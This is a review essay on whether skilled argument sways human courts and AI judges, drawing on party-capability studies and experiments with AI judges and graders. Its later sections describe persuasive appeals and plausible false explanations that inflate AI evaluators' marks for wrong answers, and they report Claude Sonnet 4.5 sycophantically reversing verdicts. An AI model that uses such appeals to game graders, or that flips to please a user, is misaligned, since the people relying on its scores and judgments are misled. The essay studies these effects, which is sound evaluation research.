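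It also inferred experience from the type of party, which is unreliable. Songer and colleagues checked 50 cases involving businesses and found that only 24 of the businesses had appeared in the courts of appeals during the previous five years. Lempert describes a study of Russian companies that did measure how often each company litigated. It found no consistent effect on how the companies managed disputes, but it didn't look at who won in court.

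Frequent court appearances don't seem to help people without money or power. Lempert points out that defendants with a criminal record get harsher sentences, and do worse before juries because prosecutors can use the record to discredit their testimony. The law itself counts the record against them, so this isn't a clean test of experience, but it does rule out the claim that anyone who goes to court often enough will start to win.

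Songer and colleagues offered indirect evidence that experience matters more than wealth. Money should help a party equally whether it is appealing or defending, but only the side that lost at trial can choose whether to appeal. In their data, the appealing party's status had more effect than the defending party's, as one would expect if experienced parties choose their appeals well. Lempert suggested instead that government lawyers may drop weak appeals because they are too busy to bring them all, or because losing would hurt their careers, while private lawyers usually get paid whether or not the appeal succeeds. On either account, the advantage comes from choosing cases, so it isn't evidence of better argument.

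Lempert also complained that win rates don't show who comes out ahead. A company that settles every case it expects to lose will have an excellent record in court, even if the settlements cost it a great deal. A win rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims are valid. In one of Lempert's hypothetical examples, businesses win 90% of their debt claims but 95% of the claims are valid, so they win less often than the merits justify.

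### Separating the lawyer from the client

One-shotters can hire lawyers who are repeat players. Someone with a single injury claim may have a lawyer who has handled hundreds, which could make up for much of the client's inexperience. Galanter considered this but expected lawyers to widen the gap on the whole, because repeat players buy more legal work, buy it more steadily and pay more for it. Lempert thought Galanter underrated the lawyers. He cites Dotan's study of Israel's High Court, in which richer parties did slightly better than poorer ones against public agencies, but the advantage disappeared when the poorer parties had lawyers too.

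Wheeler and colleagues made a rough attempt to separate the two influences. In private disputes, appellants with a law firm won 41.7% of the time against opponents with a solo lawyer, while appellants with a solo lawyer won 34.7% against opponents with a firm. So the type of lawyer seemed to matter. But the stronger party still had an advantage of 5.4 points when both sides had firms and 6.2 points when both had solo lawyers.

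Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, had better data. For cases from 1997 to 2002, they scored each side's legal team on how many lawyers it had, whether the arguing lawyer had attended an elite law school, and how many earlier cases in these courts that lawyer had worked on. Stronger parties did hire better teams by this measure. Lawyers arguing for the federal government had a median of 19 earlier cases, compared with 5 for those arguing for large corporations, although more of the corporations' lawyers had attended elite schools.

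The teams also affected the judges' votes. Szmer and colleagues compared appellants whose teams were unusually strong relative to their opponents' (one standard deviation above the average) with appellants whose teams were unusually weak (one standard deviation below). The first group was 8 percentage points more likely to get a judge's vote. But good teams tend to work for strong clients, and when the researchers also accounted for the type of client, the difference fell to 4 points.

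Those 4 points are an estimate of what better lawyers themselves add. The estimate could be too high, because good lawyers may attract or choose better cases. It could also be too low, because law school and headcount are weak measures of how well somebody argued, and the analysis may have attributed some of the lawyer's effect to the client.

Better lawyers explain very little of the federal government's success. When the government was appealing, judges were 37 points more likely to side with the appellant, and accounting for the lawyers only reduced this to 36 points. The judges whom Szmer and colleagues interviewed suggested other reasons. The law often requires courts to defer to government agencies, and burdens of proof often favour the government. A judge who follows these rules is applying the standard that defines merit in the case, even if the government wrote it. The judges also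 knew that the government screens its appeals and rarely brings hopeless ones.

Several judges said they trusted government lawyers more than other lawyers. One appreciated that they often pointed out the arguments on both sides. This trust has a rational basis, since a lawyer who will be back next month has a good reason not to mislead the court. But it may also make it harder for a stranger with an equally honest brief to convince the judge. Part of what looks like skill in arguing may therefore be reputation, which a one-shotter has no chance to build.

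These results leave most of Lempert's objection standing. The types of client in the 2016 study still combine experience, money and government status. The study did measure the lawyers' experience directly, but in the main analysis Szmer and colleagues found no significant effect of experience by itself, although law school and team size both had one. (In the analysis that singled out the federal government, experience did have an effect and law school did not.)

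The study also weakens the earlier argument for experience over wealth. When Szmer and colleagues left out the federal government's cases, strong appellants no longer did better than weak ones, but strong respondents still did, the reverse of what Songer and colleagues found. The earlier pattern may therefore have come largely from the federal government, though the two studies cover different years and only the later one controls for lawyers.

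### Companies in private arbitration

A company can also take a dispute out of the courts. Lempert describes how companies do this with contracts of adhesion, whose standard terms a customer or employee did not negotiate and may never have noticed. These terms can send a claim to a private arbitrator. This is an especially strong form of Galanter's advantage of foresight, because the company has decided where and how the dispute will be heard before anyone makes an argument.

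If customers or employees win less often against companies that arbitrate frequently, the reason could be the company, its law firm or which cases it settles. The company may have learned from earlier disputes and kept better records. Its law firm may know the arbitrators and the standard arguments, and a company facing its first claim could get the same advantage by hiring that firm. Or the company may settle the claims it expects to lose, so that arbitrators mostly see weak ones. An arbitrator who depends on being chosen again may also not want to annoy a company that arbitrates often.

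Raw win rates can't separate these explanations, but more detailed comparisons could. If frequent companies win more because of their law firms, a first-time company with the same firm should do about as well. If they win more because they choose which cases to fight, the gap should shrink once a study counts the settlements and what they were worth. If they win more because arbitrators hope for future work, they should do better before arbitrators they can choose again than before arbitrators assigned by lottery. Only the law firm explanation is mainly about arguing, and even there, knowing the arbitrator may matter as much as the arguments.

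The alternative to a procedure also matters, as Lempert points out about disputes that companies decide internally. Even a brief review before a dismissal may protect a worker better than a system in which the employer can fire people at will and no court will hear the complaint. The procedure can therefore leave workers better off than before even if their win rate against repeat players is low.

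### What is left for skill in argument

The most direct evidence on skill comes from an older study by Marvell, which Wheeler and colleagues summarise. Marvell read the briefs and arguments in 109 appeals to one state supreme court and judged which side had done the better job. The two sides were about equal in nearly 40% of them. In the rest, the better side won almost three quarters of the time, and it almost always won in the few cases where the difference was very large.

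That effect looks large, but Marvell's ratings probably measured some of the case's merit along with the lawyer's skill, because good cases are easier to argue well. Other signs of skill predicted wins less well. Lawyers with more experience, or with higher ratings from fellow lawyers, were no more likely to win, although graduates of top law schools won against other lawyers almost twice as often as they lost. The judges disagreed about how much good advocacy affects results.

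Together, the appellate studies support a modest effect of lawyers' skill, perhaps a few percentage points between a weak team and a strong one. They don't show that this skill is presentational. Szmer and colleagues expected larger teams to win more because they can do more research, rehearse the argument and prepare for the other side's objections, and much of that work draws on informative skill.

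Skill may also count for more when judges are short of time. Songer and colleagues suggest this is one reason stronger parties did so much better in the federal courts of appeals than in the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court chooses a few hard cases, in which the judges' own views tend to decide the result. The courts of appeals have to take every case within their jurisdiction, and their busy judges may rely on the parties to identify the issues.

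## Does an AI judge's verdict in a legal dispute depend on who argues it?

Researchers who study human appeals can't give the same case to a strong lawyer and then to a weak one. This is easy with language models, because a model can argue either side of a dispute repeatedly and the AI judge doesn't remember earlier hearings. Suttle and Lillis used this to test how much an AI judge's verdict depends on the advocate.

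### The same cases, argued by different advocates

Suttle and Lillis wanted hard legal questions, since an easy question should get the same answer however well anyone argues it. They used a method from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, and looked for appeals in which at least one judge dissented. A dissent shows that experienced judges can read the same law differently. They chose 15 of these cases, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

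OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. They were chosen because preliminary tests had suggested that some were much more persuasive than others. For each side of each of the 15 cases, each advocate wrote five arguments from the facts alone and five more after reading a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. Each argument made the strongest honest case the advocate could in at most 300 words. This produced 300 arguments per advocate and 1,200 in total.

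For each trial, the researchers drew a case at random and then an argument for each party, always from two different advocates. The judge saw the facts, the central legal question and the two arguments in random order, without being told who wrote them. It reasoned step by step and named a winner. There were 20 judge set-ups. Most came in pairs that used the same model, or two closely related models, with one set-up reasoning more than the other before it answered. Every set-up received the same 1,200 prompts, which gave 24,000 verdicts.

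The advocates were randomly assigned, so they could not choose their cases, and none of them had a rich client or a reputation at the courthouse. Both advocates also started from the same facts, which rules out much of what the legal aid lawyers did for tenants in Manhattan, such as tracing missing welfare payments. The only advantage an advocate could still have was skill at building a short legal argument.

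### Measuring persuadability

For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis count how many times each one beat the other. If the advocates won m1 and m2 times in n trials, then:

pairwise persuadability = |m1 − m2| / 2n

Suppose one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25. The difference is 50, and dividing it by 200 gives 0.25, which is how far the better advocate's 75% win rate is from an even split. The measure runs from 0 to 0.5. Suttle and Lillis combine the differences across all six pairs of advocates to get an average for each judge.

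The vertical bars in the formula remove any minus sign, so lucky streaks in opposite directions can't cancel out. Even a judge that ignored the advocates would therefore score above zero, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 50 heads. Over 100 trials, its score would average about 0.04. Each pair of advocates met about 100 times before each judge in each version of the experiment, so 0.04 is the benchmark for these results. The average score from luck alone would be higher with fewer trials.

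A low score is also ambiguous, since firm and confused judges can both get one. Suppose the stronger advocate's skill adds 1 to the total in the illustrative formula from the first section. If the judge rates every case as evenly balanced, the stronger advocate wins 73% of the time, and persuadability is 0.23.

Now suppose the judge gives skill the same weight but thinks one side of each case is better, by an amount that adds 2 to the total. The stronger advocate wins 95% of the time when arguing for that side and 27% when arguing against it. The average is 61%, so persuadability falls to 0.11. Finally, suppose the judge has no views on the cases and decides half of them by tossing a coin. The stronger advocate wins about 62% of the time, and persuadability is 0.12. The two judges have almost the same score, even though a party would much prefer the one with opinions to the one who tosses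 a coin.

### How much the advocate mattered

All 20 judges favoured some advocates over others by more than chance would explain. Average persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning that the more successful advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The lowest score is only about twice what chance alone would produce. But the strongest advocate beat the weakest in about 63% of trials before the least sensitive judge and in over 90% before the most sensitive, DeepSeek's chat model. GPT-5.1 was generally the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest.

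The large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the less persuadable judges, with averages of about 0.10 to 0.13. Even so, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 66% to 79% of the trials they judged. At a rate of 70%, the same party would win 70% of the time with the stronger advocate and 30% of the time with the weaker one.

Three of the advocates also served as judges, and a model may prefer arguments written in its own style. Such a preference can't explain the main result, though, because no DeepSeek model argued in the contest, and DeepSeek's models were still more sensitive to the choice of advocate than GPT-5.1 was.

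These effects look much larger than the 4 to 8 percentage points Szmer and colleagues found between strong and weak legal teams in US appeals, but the comparison is unfair to the AI judges. Suttle and Lillis deliberately picked cases on which judges had split, and skill matters most in close cases. The gap in ability between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 may also be wider than that between two typical law firms. Suttle and Lillis did not show the same arguments to experienced human judges, which they name as an important next step, so it's hard to say whether 0.10 is high or low.

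### Firm judges and confused ones

Within a family of models, the larger one was usually less persuadable than the smaller one, as earlier research on persuasion would suggest. But GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average persuadability when it ran with minimal reasoning. Suttle and Lillis suspected that this result came more from guessing than from resistance to persuasion, and they ran further tests to find out.

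One test repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. This changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, even though order has no legal significance. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the highest rate, while a judge that tossed a coin would change about half. Three of the 20 judges leaned reliably towards the party presented first, and five towards the party presented second. The other 12 had no clear overall lean but still changed some verdicts.

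Part of this is noise. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked leading models the same legal questions several times and found that the models sometimes named a different winner, even at the setting that makes their output as predictable as possible. To account for this, Suttle and Lillis had their judges decide each case repeatedly without any arguments. The judges gave their usual answer between 71% and 97% of the time. Suttle and Lillis conclude that reversing the order had a larger effect than noise for almost all of the judges.

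The evidence that order affects verdicts is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but less so for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At its higher reasoning setting, Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs should disagree at most about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). Reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts. Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time at the same kind of setting, so two identical runs could disagree up to 15% of the time. Reversing the order changed only 11% of its verdicts, so order may have had no effect on them.

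In another test, the judge decided a case from the facts alone, then received one argument from GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against and none for the other side. The table shows six of the judges, with the large commercial models at their higher reasoning setting and GPT-5 nano at its lowest. The averages come from trials in which the advocates had only the facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns because Google had retired the older version.

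| Judge | Average persuadability with two advocates | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |
| DeepSeek chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |

The first five judges have almost the same scores in the first column but very different scores in the other two. GPT-5 nano and Magistral Small, a small open model from the French company Mistral, were swayed by a single argument more than 80% of the time. A judge can be swayed by one argument just by finding it plausible, but to be swayed by the better of two, it has to work out which is better. A judge that can't do this will find both plausible and choose more or less arbitrarily. The large commercial models mostly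 kept to their original answer, which suggests that their low scores come from having views of their own. DeepSeek's chat model could apparently tell which argument was better but had weak views of its own, so the better advocate usually won.

The verdicts in individual cases support this reading. The large commercial models had a statistically reliable preference for one party, regardless of who argued, in 73% to 87% of the cases. For GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, the figure was 40% to 53%.

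Firm views aren't necessarily correct, however. When the large commercial models reliably preferred one party, that party had won in the real court only 36% to 55% of the time. This doesn't prove the models wrong, since there were only 15 cases and at least one real judge had dissented in each. But it does mean that even a capable model's resistance to advocates isn't evidence that it is deciding on the merits.

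One result suggests that the large models are not always steady. Suttle and Lillis also presented the single opposing argument as a reply in a conversation that included the judge's earlier verdict. GPT-5.1 changed its mind slightly less often in this setup, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from changing 11% of its verdicts to changing 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. With two advocates there is no single user to agree with, but the problem would return in a system that let only the losing party reply to a draft decision.

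### Better law or better writing?

None of this shows whether the judges rewarded informative or presentational skill. Suttle and Lillis looked for evidence in several ways, and the results suggest that legal content had some influence but don't show how much.

Some advocates had read a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, and their results give the most direct clue to why GPT-4o was losing. The summary probably contained the best points available, since leading professionals had argued these cases and their points had convinced at least some appeal judges. If GPT-4o was losing because it missed good points, the summary should have helped it catch up. The gaps between advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

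Suttle and Lillis then had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself before four judges, with one copy working from the summary and the other from the facts alone. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups. If the summary made no difference, this result would happen once in 256 attempts, though that figure overstates the evidence because the same two advocates appeared before all four judges. The effects were small, with GPT-4o winning between 56% and 68% of the time when it had the summary, and GPT-5.1 between 51% and 59%. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself.

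So better points help, and they help the weaker advocate more, but a large gap remains between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Attributing all of that gap to style would be a mistake, because a summary of good points doesn't tell an advocate how to apply them to the facts or answer the obvious objection. Doing these things well gives the judge relevant reasons, so it is also an informative skill.

The cases came from three legal systems, and language models have probably read far more about US law than about Irish law. If judges respond to legal content, Suttle and Lillis reasoned, they should be better at telling strong arguments from weak ones in US cases, and so more persuadable there. Persuadability was higher for US cases than for Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons (20 judges, with and without the real lawyers' arguments). For Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher reasoning setting, with advocates that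 had only the facts, persuadability was 0.20 in US cases and 0.07 in Irish ones. Each pair of advocates met only about 32 times in the Irish cases, and chance alone would give about 0.07 with so few trials, so the Irish result gives no sign that Claude's verdicts depended on who was arguing.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the opposite result would also have been easy to explain. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge that knows the law well might be harder to persuade, because it needs the advocates less. With five cases from each country, the difference could also come from the particular cases. Differences between the three systems were statistically significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons.

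Suttle and Lillis also examined what the advocates wrote and found that making more points did not reliably win. The advocate with more points did significantly better before five of the judges, including all four versions of the Chinese model Qwen3, but significantly worse before both versions of Gemini 3 Pro and one version of GPT-5.1. These counts are rough. Two research assistants counted the points in 50 arguments and agreed on the number for only one of them, and a language model then counted the points in the full set.

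The type of argument may matter more. Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. GPT-4o made purpose its main argument 66% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-5.1. Both models argued each side of every case, so this difference can't be due to one having more weak cases, where an advocate might turn to purpose because the wording is against them. If GPT-5.1 won partly by finding support in the text of the law, the judges had a good reason to side with it. However, this evidence is tentative, because the model that classified the arguments matched the human label for the main argument in only half of the 50 arguments checked.

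Finally, two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last.

The AI judges may therefore be responding to something in GPT-4o's writing that trained lawyers don't consider a weakness, or they may have detected real weaknesses that the graduates overlooked. The graduates' choices are too noisy to show which explanation is right. One graduate preferred GPT-4o's argument in 44% of the comparisons that included it and the other in 49%, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 50%. A larger group of experienced lawyers would make it possible to tell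 whether the AI judges' preferences differ from those of lawyers.

### Emotional appeals and the advocate's identity

Suttle and Lillis told their advocates to be honest and faithful to the facts, which left little room for theatrics. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested something close to a cruder presentational skill, appealing to the judge's sympathy. Twenty models played jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views in 500 invented, deliberately controversial American criminal cases. Each juror decided the case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant expressed remorse, asked for sympathy or justified what had happened.

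The statement left between 68% and 86% of decisions unchanged, depending on the model. With 15 of the 20 models, it made the average verdict slightly harsher. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, and others thought the statement was inconsistent with the evidence. The average verdict moved by at most about 0.6 in either direction on a severity scale from 0 to 15.

So a defendant can't count on an emotional appeal to win over an AI judge. But Wu mainly compared having a statement with having none, which doesn't isolate the effect of speaking well, because a statement also tells the jury what the defendant says happened. A lawyer rated the emotional force of each statement, and with a modest majority of models, more forceful statements led to more lenient verdicts. A better predictor of the verdict was whether the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. This is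 weak evidence about an AI adjudicator told to be neutral, since these jurors were told to play people with strong opinions.

In the trials by Suttle and Lillis, the judge had no information about who wrote each argument. A real case file might include the lawyers' names and perhaps much more. For *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) produced 177,100 versions of real Chinese criminal cases by changing details that should have no legal effect, such as the defendant's ethnicity or the defence lawyer's gender. They had 16 models decide the cases, and every model's sentences changed with such details. Procedural details, including those about the lawyers and judges, produced slightly more bias than details about the crime and the people involved in it.

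That overall result combines dozens of details, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for lawyers in particular. But it means an AI judge might treat two advocates differently when they say exactly the same thing. Evaluating the arguments more carefully wouldn't fix this, although removing the lawyers' details from the file might.

### Did the better advocate deserve to win?

The main limit of the experiment by Suttle and Lillis is that its disputes have no accepted right answers, so nobody can say whether GPT-5.1's wins made the verdicts better or worse. If GPT-5.1 tended to find the strongest legal point for whichever side it argued, a good judge should have sided with it more often than with GPT-4o. In that case, the judges with an average of 0.20 may have weighed the arguments properly, and those with 0.10 may have given the better ones too little weight. If GPT-5.1 mostly won by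 sounding more authoritative, the judges with 0.10 did better. The evidence on content suggests that GPT-5.1 won partly through stronger legal points and partly by sounding more authoritative.

In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used real Chinese civil cases so that they could compare the simulated verdict with the actual court's judgment, though courts can be wrong. Language models played the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge through the stages of a trial, and an AI evaluator scored how closely the result matched the real judgment. In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues strengthened one party's instructions and left the other party and the judge unchanged.

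Over 30 cases, the judge's verdicts scored an average of 5.47 for closeness to the real ones when both parties were ordinary. The average rose to 5.82 with a stronger plaintiff and fell to 4.91 with a stronger defendant. Changing only the order of the evidence lowered it from 5.47 to 5.09. So more skill on one side could move the same judge's verdicts closer to the real ones or further away, depending on which side had it.

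Chen and colleagues suggest that a clear plaintiff helps by defining what the case is about, including who should pay and how much, which would count as informative skill. A simpler explanation is that real plaintiffs may have won most of these cases. Anything that helped the simulated plaintiff would then improve the match with the real outcomes, even if the judge understood the case no better. Looking at the cases that real plaintiffs lost could distinguish the two explanations. The sample is also small, and the same model, Kimi K2.5, both decided the simulated cases and scored the results.

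A more basic question is whether AI judges recognise good legal reasoning, and the evidence from a Polish exam is discouraging. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment in a set case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models write one under the same time limit as human candidates. The official examiners marked these judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had a marking scheme and an outline of the correct answers.

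| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed with the examiners and passed comfortably with GPT-4o. They disagreed most over the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 marks. The examiners found that all three models misapplied provisions and sometimes cited ones that don't exist, and gave them zero. GPT-4o gave each model 28. On style and language, worth 10 marks, the examiners and GPT-4o differed by only one mark for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

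Karp and colleagues warn of "deceptive fluency". GPT-4.1's judgment in particular looked so professional that the examiners first thought it was sound, and they found its faults only on a closer reading. The obvious interpretation is that GPT-4o assessed the judgment by its professional appearance and missed the faults.

But the marks for Bielik don't fit this well. The examiners found its text so short and disjointed that it was hard to understand, and they gave it 3 out of 10 for language. If GPT-4o had been rewarding polish, it should have marked Bielik far below the others. It put Bielik only 3 points behind GPT-4.1, whereas the examiners put it 29 points behind. GPT-4o seems to have given high marks to anything that resembled a judgment. In the illustrative formula, this suggests that *a*, the weight on merit, is very low, but it gives little evidence about *b*, the weight on skill.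 A judge like that wouldn't necessarily favour the better writer, but a party that was right on the law would benefit very little from it.

The study was small, with three texts and one AI evaluator, which was no longer among the best models when the study was published. The examiners knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made them stricter, although they denied it. Even so, the difference between 0 and 28 marks out of 30 is too large for strictness to explain, because whether a provision exists doesn't depend on how strict the examiner is. Marking an exam also differs from hearing a dispute, where the opponent has a strong reason to point out an invented provision, though this protects a party only if its own advocate checks the citation.

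## Do AI evaluators score the answer or the way it is presented?

An AI evaluator often marks one answer at a time, with no opponent to point out an invented source or an arithmetic error. It has to find such mistakes itself, and whoever produced the answer usually wants a high mark.

### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Mathematics is a good way to test whether presentation sways AI judges, because persuasive wording can't make a wrong solution correct. Hwang and colleagues tested seven kinds of persuasive appeal, including the two discussed in the first section. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate mistakes for up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, and human reviewers checked that a reader could follow the reasoning. The researchers then added persuasive sentences without changing the mathematics.

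The last four columns of the table show the published changes in marks, averaged over the six benchmarks, for the four judges in the main results.

| Appeal | What the added sentences suggest | Marks rose (of 24 combinations) | GPT-3.5 | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | The writer worked hard and expects fair treatment | 23 | +2.6% | +2.1% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
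| Consistency | The judge has approved similar work before | 22 | +4.9% | +2.4% | +4.0% | +1.7% |
| Identity | A judge that values logic will agree | 20 | +4.6% | +1.5% | +1.1% | 0.0% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | +4.6% | +1.4% | +0.9% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | The judge is perceptive | 16 | +0.5% | +1.1% | +0.9% | −1.1% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | +0.6% | +1.4% | −0.4% | −4.5% |
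| Pity | The writer faced difficult conditions | 7 | −1.2% | +0.8% | −1.7% | −1.8% |

The largest rise in any combination was 8%, from an average mark of 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5, when GPT-3.5 marked competition problems with the appeal to consistency added. GPT-4o's marks fell by an average of 0.7% across all seven appeals, and it clearly penalised solutions that claimed popular support. However, a writer who knows which appeals work can still manipulate GPT-4o's marks by using only those.

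Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. Among the 14 judges in the full study, persuasion raised marks more often with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion one, and more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may respond more to persuasion because it understands the persuasive language better. All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best current models.

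Combining appeals raised marks by more than the sum of their separate effects. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, appeals to consistency and identity together raised marks by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. On the benchmark with the largest rise, the two appeals raised marks by only 2.6% and 1.4% when used alone.

The same judge also compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions. When the appeal to consistency was added to one solution in each pair, that solution's win rate rose from 36% to 42%. The other solution's win rate barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%, while ties fell from 23% to 17.5%. So the appeal mostly broke ties, much as needless repetition did in Remeli and Hardt's experiment.

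In a test with Qwen 2.5 14B on one benchmark, telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to identity and effort. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the effect of persuasive language, because the judge worked that language into its justification.

The marks before any persuasion may be more worrying. GPT-3.5 gave these flawed solutions an average of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, while GPT-4o gave them 2.6 to 3.3. A solution with one slip reasonably earns some credit, but the gap between the two judges is several times larger than the effect of any appeal. Choosing a judge that detects errors would help more here than choosing one that resists such appeals.

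The experiment also can't show whether persuasion makes a judge worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, because every solution in it was wrong. If the same sentences raised the marks of correct solutions by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

### A plausible explanation is enough

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested this with questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause AI errors. Fourteen models judged 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones against the image, without seeing a reference solution. Each answer appeared either by itself or with an ordinary explanation, step-by-step reasoning, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques.

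| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges accept more of everything. The study uses signal detection theory, a way of separating how well a judge tells two things apart from how readily it says yes:

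discrimination d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

threshold c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower threshold, c, means a greater readiness to accept. With the averages in the table, an ordinary explanation raises d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. The study calculated both measures separately for each judge and found the same pattern. The threshold fell clearly, but the change in discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero.

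The harm depends on how people use the judge. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and its score is the judge's approval rate. The judge would accept about 67% of the answers without explanations and about 79% with ordinary explanations. Adding explanations would therefore raise the model's score by 12 points even though its answers were no more accurate. In a contest where every answer has an explanation, a lower threshold for approval matters much less because every answer benefits.

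The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. Someone who checks only an AI evaluator's accuracy could easily miss that it has become worse at catching errors.

More rhetoric didn't make the persuasive arguments more harmful. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each argument contained beyond a description of the evidence, and across the 41 techniques the ratings didn't correlate with harm. Arguments that used threats lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, compared with 14.4 for arguments that simply packed in information. The ratings covered a fairly narrow range, from about 1.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, so the study doesn't rule out an effect from more extravagant rhetoric.

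In one control, generic text that resembled an explanation but had nothing to do with the question made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer. In another, reasoning taken from a different question made them much less willing. These results suggest that an explanation helped only when it supported the particular answer, so the judges were paying attention to content. However, they failed to check that content against the image.

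This suggests that credible false content is a bigger danger than ornament, at least for judges like these. The usual defences remove headings, flattery and emotional language from an answer but leave a false, sensible-sounding reason in place. An explanation of a wrong answer looks exactly like an informative one, and only someone who checks the facts can tell them apart. Hwang and colleagues' results fit this only partly. Their appeals to consistency and to authority made false factual claims and worked on most judges, but their appeal to effort also worked on most judges, even though it made no claim about the mathematics.

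Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly by themselves, but these explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer more than a third of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% of the time with the generic text.

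Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations, though explanations misled Luna on another set of images. The other four commercial models lost between 4 and 13 points, and the open models lost about 20 on average.

Changing the instructions helped more here than it did with the maths judges. In a test of ten judges, telling them to decide conservatively raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. But the benefit of the conservative instruction varied widely, from adding 22.7 points for one Gemma model to subtracting one point for an InternVL model, so a user would have to test it on each judge.

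### Length, confidence and cited authority

Early research on AI evaluators focused on simpler cues. Ye and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. When they padded one of two answers without improving it, the judges kept their original choice 88% to 98% of the time. The judges made the same choice at least 97% of the time when shown the unaltered pairs again, so padding had a modest effect. Some judges were less likely to choose an answer after it was padded.

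More recent work also gives no reason to think that AI evaluators simply favor longer answers. In Remeli and Hardt's study, repetition made answers longer but hurt their evaluations. A long chain of reasoning differs from repetition because it contains claims that seem to support the answer. The study of image-reading judges cites work by Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) in which fluent reasoning misled even strong judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which examines subjective preferences in AI judges, separates verbosity from completeness of reasoning, which a simple correction for length can't do.

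Confidence is harder to study, because a writer who has checked an answer has good reason to sound sure of it. The lower marks for the appeal to pity offer limited evidence. In the example Hwang and colleagues give, the writer also concedes that the solution may have limitations, so the judges may have been reacting to that admission rather than to the appeal. If so, they penalize honest expressions of doubt, and a writer who is confidently wrong avoids that penalty. In this experiment, the judges would have been right to treat the admission as a sign of error, because the solutions were wrong.

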